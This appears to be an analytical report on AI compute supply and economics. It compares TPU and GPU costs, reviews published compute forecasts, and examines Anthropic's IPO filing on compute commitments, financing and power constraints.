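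When wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) are the limit, compute per wafer matters more than compute per dollar, and the cheaper chip may not be the better choice. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwoods. A Rubin has an 8-bit peak of about 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and an Ironwood 4.6 × 10^15, so the Rubins would provide nearly 1.8 times as much compute. The real difference is probably smaller, because Nvidia's racks also use N3 wafers for processors and switches, and Google's eighth-generation chips may do better than Ironwood. But moving wafers from Rubin to Ironwood would probably reduce the world's supply of compute, even if it saved money.

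Scarcity also affects rental prices. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) found in *AI Value Capture* that one-year H100 rental prices had risen 40% from their October 2025 low, although the chip was over three years old. They put a five-year GB300 rental at about $0.70 an hour per 10^15 FLOP/s of peak 8-bit performance. At that rate, Google would charge about $3.22 per chip-hour for Ironwood, twice the $1.60 Anthropic reportedly pays. The renter would lose the discount even though Google's cost had not changed.

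Competition seems to hold down Nvidia's prices. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could charge much more for Vera Rubin but doesn't, partly to avoid driving customers to other chips. However, a smaller margin for Nvidia doesn't increase the supply of wafers. Nishball and colleagues also think buyers such as Anthropic have to use Nvidia's chips because the same upstream bottlenecks limit TPUs and Trainium.

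Supply looks likely to limit the world's total compute more than price does through at least 2027. Price could matter more later if cheaper compute raises demand enough to justify more factories. For a single laboratory, price already matters because it affects how much of the limited supply the laboratory can afford.

### How long laboratories can outgrow supply

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% between them. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, faster than the world's stock, which roughly tripled in 2025. A lab can keep outgrowing the world's stock by taking a larger share of it, but only until the lab and its rivals hold most of the supply.

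Epoch AI illustrates this with two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase theirs 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in five. The November 2026 dashboard shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing more slowly, at 2.5x a year. If the total stock slowed to that rate, the two would reach 80% in about three years. Once they reach 80%, continuing to grow 4x a year would require AI capital spending, which might be about $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

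Cheaper chips don't add to this headroom. Going from 20% to 80% takes only two doublings, and a 52% discount that let both laboratories double their compute would use up one of them.

Individual training runs have more room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one H100) were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. At 30% MFU, they could do about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 0.3% of that. If training runs grew 5x a year and supply grew 2.5x, that share would double every year and reach about 11% after five years. A final training run can therefore grow faster than supply for longer than a laboratory's total compute can, if the laboratory gives the run a growing share of that compute.

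### Custom chips in published forecasts

Forecasts that start from budgets are the most sensitive to chip prices. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which forecast AI progress from the compute that training might need, assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Epoch AI later found almost the same doubling time, 2.46 years, for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, a dataset with no TPUs or other custom chips. Doubling every 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, or 4x over five years, compared with 7.3x at the newer study's 49% a year. Excluding Trainium2 and the TPU v6e removes about half of the difference between the two annual rates, though the studies measure performance differently and only the newer one weights chips by sales.

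Custom chips matter much less in a forecast that starts from supply. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, multiplied growth in chip production (1.65x a year) by growth in chip efficiency (1.35x) to get growth of about 2.25x a year in the world's stock of compute. Packaging and memory determine the production figure. Dean used Nvidia's efficiency trend as a proxy for all chips, reasoning that TPUs depend on the same advances in manufacturing.

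Dean included Google's cost advantage in the spending figures. In 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on servers per H100-equivalent it added, while four other large buyers spent $36,000 to $39,000. Dean projected that the gap would nearly close in 2025, with Google spending $20,000 and the others $22,000 to $23,000, but SemiAnalysis' later estimates suggest that it didn't. A wider gap changes how much Google pays in Dean's model, but not the number of chips in the world. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on the same model for its projections to 2031.

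Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that TPUs matter because they can serve larger models. A group of 256 Ironwood TPUs has 49 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 14 to 20 in an Nvidia GB200 or GB300 rack. Nesov expects this to let Google and Anthropic offer larger flagship models in 2026 and 2027, while companies without TPUs at that scale wait for a later Nvidia system that will mostly arrive in 2029. This forecast could be right even if TPUs cost as much as GPUs.

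Dean's forecast of total supply has held up well. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then. Dean was wrong to think that wafers were very unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. The forecast's largest error seems to be in the size of training runs. It had a leading company finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4, which was still the largest known run that summer. Laboratories may have trained larger models without disclosing it. Dean also assumed that training runs would take 40% of a leading company's compute, but Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. An error of that size in the training share affects a forecast more than the 52% discount does.

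## What Google's and Anthropic's records show

Google has trained its models on TPUs for years, and Anthropic rents gigawatts of TPU capacity. At the end of 2025, neither company clearly had far more compute than rivals that rely on Nvidia, which suggests that chip cost doesn't largely determine how much compute a developer has.

### Owning compute and using it

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, some three quarters of it in TPUs. With about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025, Google's share would be roughly 5 million. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used far less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and serving users:

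| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI, which relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, has the highest median, but DeepMind's interval is wide enough that either could have led. DeepMind's median is about a third of Google's fleet. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google rents much of the rest to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the company. Anthropic rents some of Google's cheap chips, which therefore count towards a competitor's total.

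How Google allocates its chips can matter as much as their price. If DeepMind had half of the fleet instead of a third, it would have about 2.5 million H100e, or 58% more. Getting the same increase on a fixed budget would require a 37% drop in chip prices.

Budgets matter even more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 compute expense was 160% of revenue. Revenue was $4.6 billion, so the expense was about $7.4 billion. OpenAI spent about 2.3 times as much as Anthropic in 2025 and ended the year with about 1.5 times the compute.

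By this measure, Anthropic got about 1.55 times as much compute per dollar, which is what a 36% discount would produce. This matches SemiAnalysis' estimate at equal utilisation, but the match is weak evidence for that estimate. The calculation divides year-end capacity by spending over the whole year, so it overstates compute per dollar more for whichever company grew faster towards the end of the year. Epoch AI also often infers a developer's compute from its spending, which requires assuming a price. If it did this for Anthropic, the 1.55 figure partly reflects the assumed price.

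### Anthropic's compute bill

The fullest public account of a laboratory's compute spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If research and development took all the rest, it cost about $6 billion in six months, more than OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024.

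Anthropic's third-quarter figures are more informative about chip prices. Its compute expense rose 77% from the previous quarter to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%. About half of the expense, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. According to the filing, this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts.

Anthropic doesn't name the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX also earned about $5.0 billion from one unnamed customer that quarter. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's capacity runs on Nvidia GPUs, so if Bloomberg is right, a company with large TPU and Trainium contracts spent about half of its compute budget on Nvidia chips at premium prices. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic couldn't get enough of the cheaper chips in time. Google also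 rents capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, even though it can get TPUs at cost.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms of most of the contracts in the October filing. *Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) adds the TPU leases through Broadcom, and Parekh's earlier account of the draft filing adds the agreements with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies.

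| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for TPUs | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Google Cloud | At least $114.5 billion | Through July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Through April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Through May 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, but either side can cancel from early 2027 on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Partly dependent on the suppliers' financing and sites |
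| Google and others, for more TPUs | $125–150 billion | Estimate for capacity delivered in 2028–2031 |

Anthropic owes the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums whether or not it uses the capacity.

Press reports gave very different totals because they added up different rows:

- **About $431 billion** is the sum of the first four rows, which are minimum spending or rent.
- **About $637 billion** adds SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda at their maximum. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* classes this additional $206 billion as "up to" or pay-on-delivery amounts.
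- **About $800 billion** seems to be a rounded total for the whole table, which comes to between $762 billion and $787 billion.
- **$567 billion** comes from a different calculation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds the top of the later TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which must be a mistake, since Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date total only about $105 billion.

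Amendments in November replaced these figures with an official total. The first amendment reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, and raised the Google Cloud minimum to $121.3 billion. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or falls under contracts that a party can already terminate. The remaining $682 billion or so is the best current estimate of firm commitments.

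Forecasters need the payment schedule more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), citing the second amendment, reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute expense. Actual spending could be higher, because chief executive Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Spending could also be lower if revenue falls short, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

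These records don't include the price of a TPU. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod of chips in the published contracts. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.60 per chip-hour is therefore unconfirmed, and the dollar commitments can't be converted into FLOP with any precision.

### Using several kinds of chip

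Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. According to the filing, its software for assigning each workload to a suitable chip and cloud took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Custom chips account for between 25% and 61% of the $637 billion in contracts. The share is 25% if only the Broadcom leases are counted, and 61% if Anthropic spends all its Google and Amazon money on TPUs and Trainium. Even at the high end, a large part of the spending goes to suppliers of ordinary GPUs.

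The third quarter suggests that the flexibility to use different chips helps a laboratory get capacity at least as much as it helps it get a low price. A laboratory that had tuned all its software for TPUs would have struggled to use SpaceX's GPUs at short notice. Because Anthropic also uses GPUs, the full TPU discount does not apply to its whole budget. If 60% of spending earns a 36% discount and the rest earns none, the average discount is about 22%, and any premium on short-term GPUs lowers it further.

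### Money and power

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the investment.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom also promises to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt.

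Broadcom's promise makes the borrowing cheaper. Most of the backed debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing carries 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. That difference overstates the value of the promise, because the backed lenders are also repaid first. Still, financing is part of TCO, so a supplier with good credit can make its chips cheaper to use without changing their price.

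The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Developers borrow to build them, a company called Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its rent to Broadcom in notes instead of cash, but this is more expensive. The notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so rent deferred for three years would grow by about 31%, nearly enough to cancel a 26% saving on the chips.

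Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's accounts support this for the next year or so. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost twice the payments due in the 12 months after September.

The conclusion is less certain for later years. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without a supplier's backing, and credit conditions for smaller cloud companies seem to have worsened since Epoch AI wrote in August. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% in October. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that if its partners lose access to financing, contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments is due by September 2027, so a credit squeeze would mostly affect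 capacity after that date.

Capacity is already short. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it has to order compute 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Global Data Center Hub, power is the tightest constraint. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, and some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas.

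OpenAI's compute growth also came mostly from using more power. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a 9.5-fold increase, while its compute rose about 17-fold. Compute per watt therefore grew only 1.8-fold, so without the additional power, better chips would have given OpenAI less than twice the compute.

Anthropic secures buildings early and chooses chips later. This could suggest that powered sites are harder to get than chips, but the approach would make sense even if they weren't, because chips lose value much faster than buildings and can require more debt. The debt for the five data centres comes to about $11 billion per gigawatt, compared with up to $34.5 billion for the TPU systems.

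### Who keeps the saving

At SemiAnalysis' 2026 costs, an Ironwood costs Google $1.33 less per hour to run than a GB300 costs its owner. If Google rents the chip out at $1.60 an hour, the customer gets 57% of that saving and Google keeps 43%. When the saving is measured against the cheaper GB200 instead, Google keeps about 70% of it. A lab that buys Ironwood keeps most of the saving in both cases.

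Google has claimed that TPUs pay back their cost in half the time GPUs take. The payback period is the upfront cost divided by yearly income after running costs. A chip that costs half as much and rents for the same price would pay back in half the time, so the claim is plausible. But customers would save nothing at that price, and if Google charged them less, its payback period would get longer. A short payback period is therefore better evidence of Google's profit than of its customers' savings. OpenAI and Oracle have reportedly also bought TPUs, though Oracle rents out computing capacity and would presumably add its own margin.

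The 30% or so that Patel and colleagues claim OpenAI saved on its Nvidia fleet probably reflects investment from Nvidia rather than a price cut. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre goes to Nvidia, so the full investment would equal about 29% of that spending. Patel and colleagues themselves suggest that Nvidia prefers to offer laboratories equity investment instead of lower prices.

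An equity investment differs from a discount because Nvidia would get shares in return. If it paid a fair price for them, OpenAI would have saved nothing. Counting such investments as discounts would also make TPUs look cheaper. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which together equal 26% of the original Google Cloud minimum. Amazon's $5 billion purchase and the $15 billion more it has offered equal 18% of its contract.

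In a forecast, supplier investment belongs in the developer's budget because it lets the developer buy more compute at the same price. A forecaster who counts it in spending growth and also lowers the price of compute by 30% counts the money twice.

### Access for smaller developers

Developers that can commit to large, long-term spending get the best terms. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) called its expanded agreement with Google and Broadcom its "most significant compute commitment to date". The agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, nearly twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's access depends on its continued commercial success. Broadcom and its financial partners want to expand their TPU financing for frontier laboratories to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

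A small developer can't offer a supplier a seven-year minimum, and Broadcom is unlikely to guarantee its debt. It has to rent for shorter periods, which even Anthropic finds much more expensive. It also wouldn't share in the savings Nvidia gives its largest customers by investing in them. Custom chips could therefore widen the cost gap between large and small developers, even if competition eventually lowers prices for everyone.

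Smaller developers might gain more from the GPUs that large laboratories give up. Anthropic's SpaceX contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the company says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If Anthropic cancels the contracts in 2027, SpaceX will need new customers for GPUs that had been bringing in about $37 billion a year. That could lower rental prices, unless another large laboratory rents all of the GPUs.
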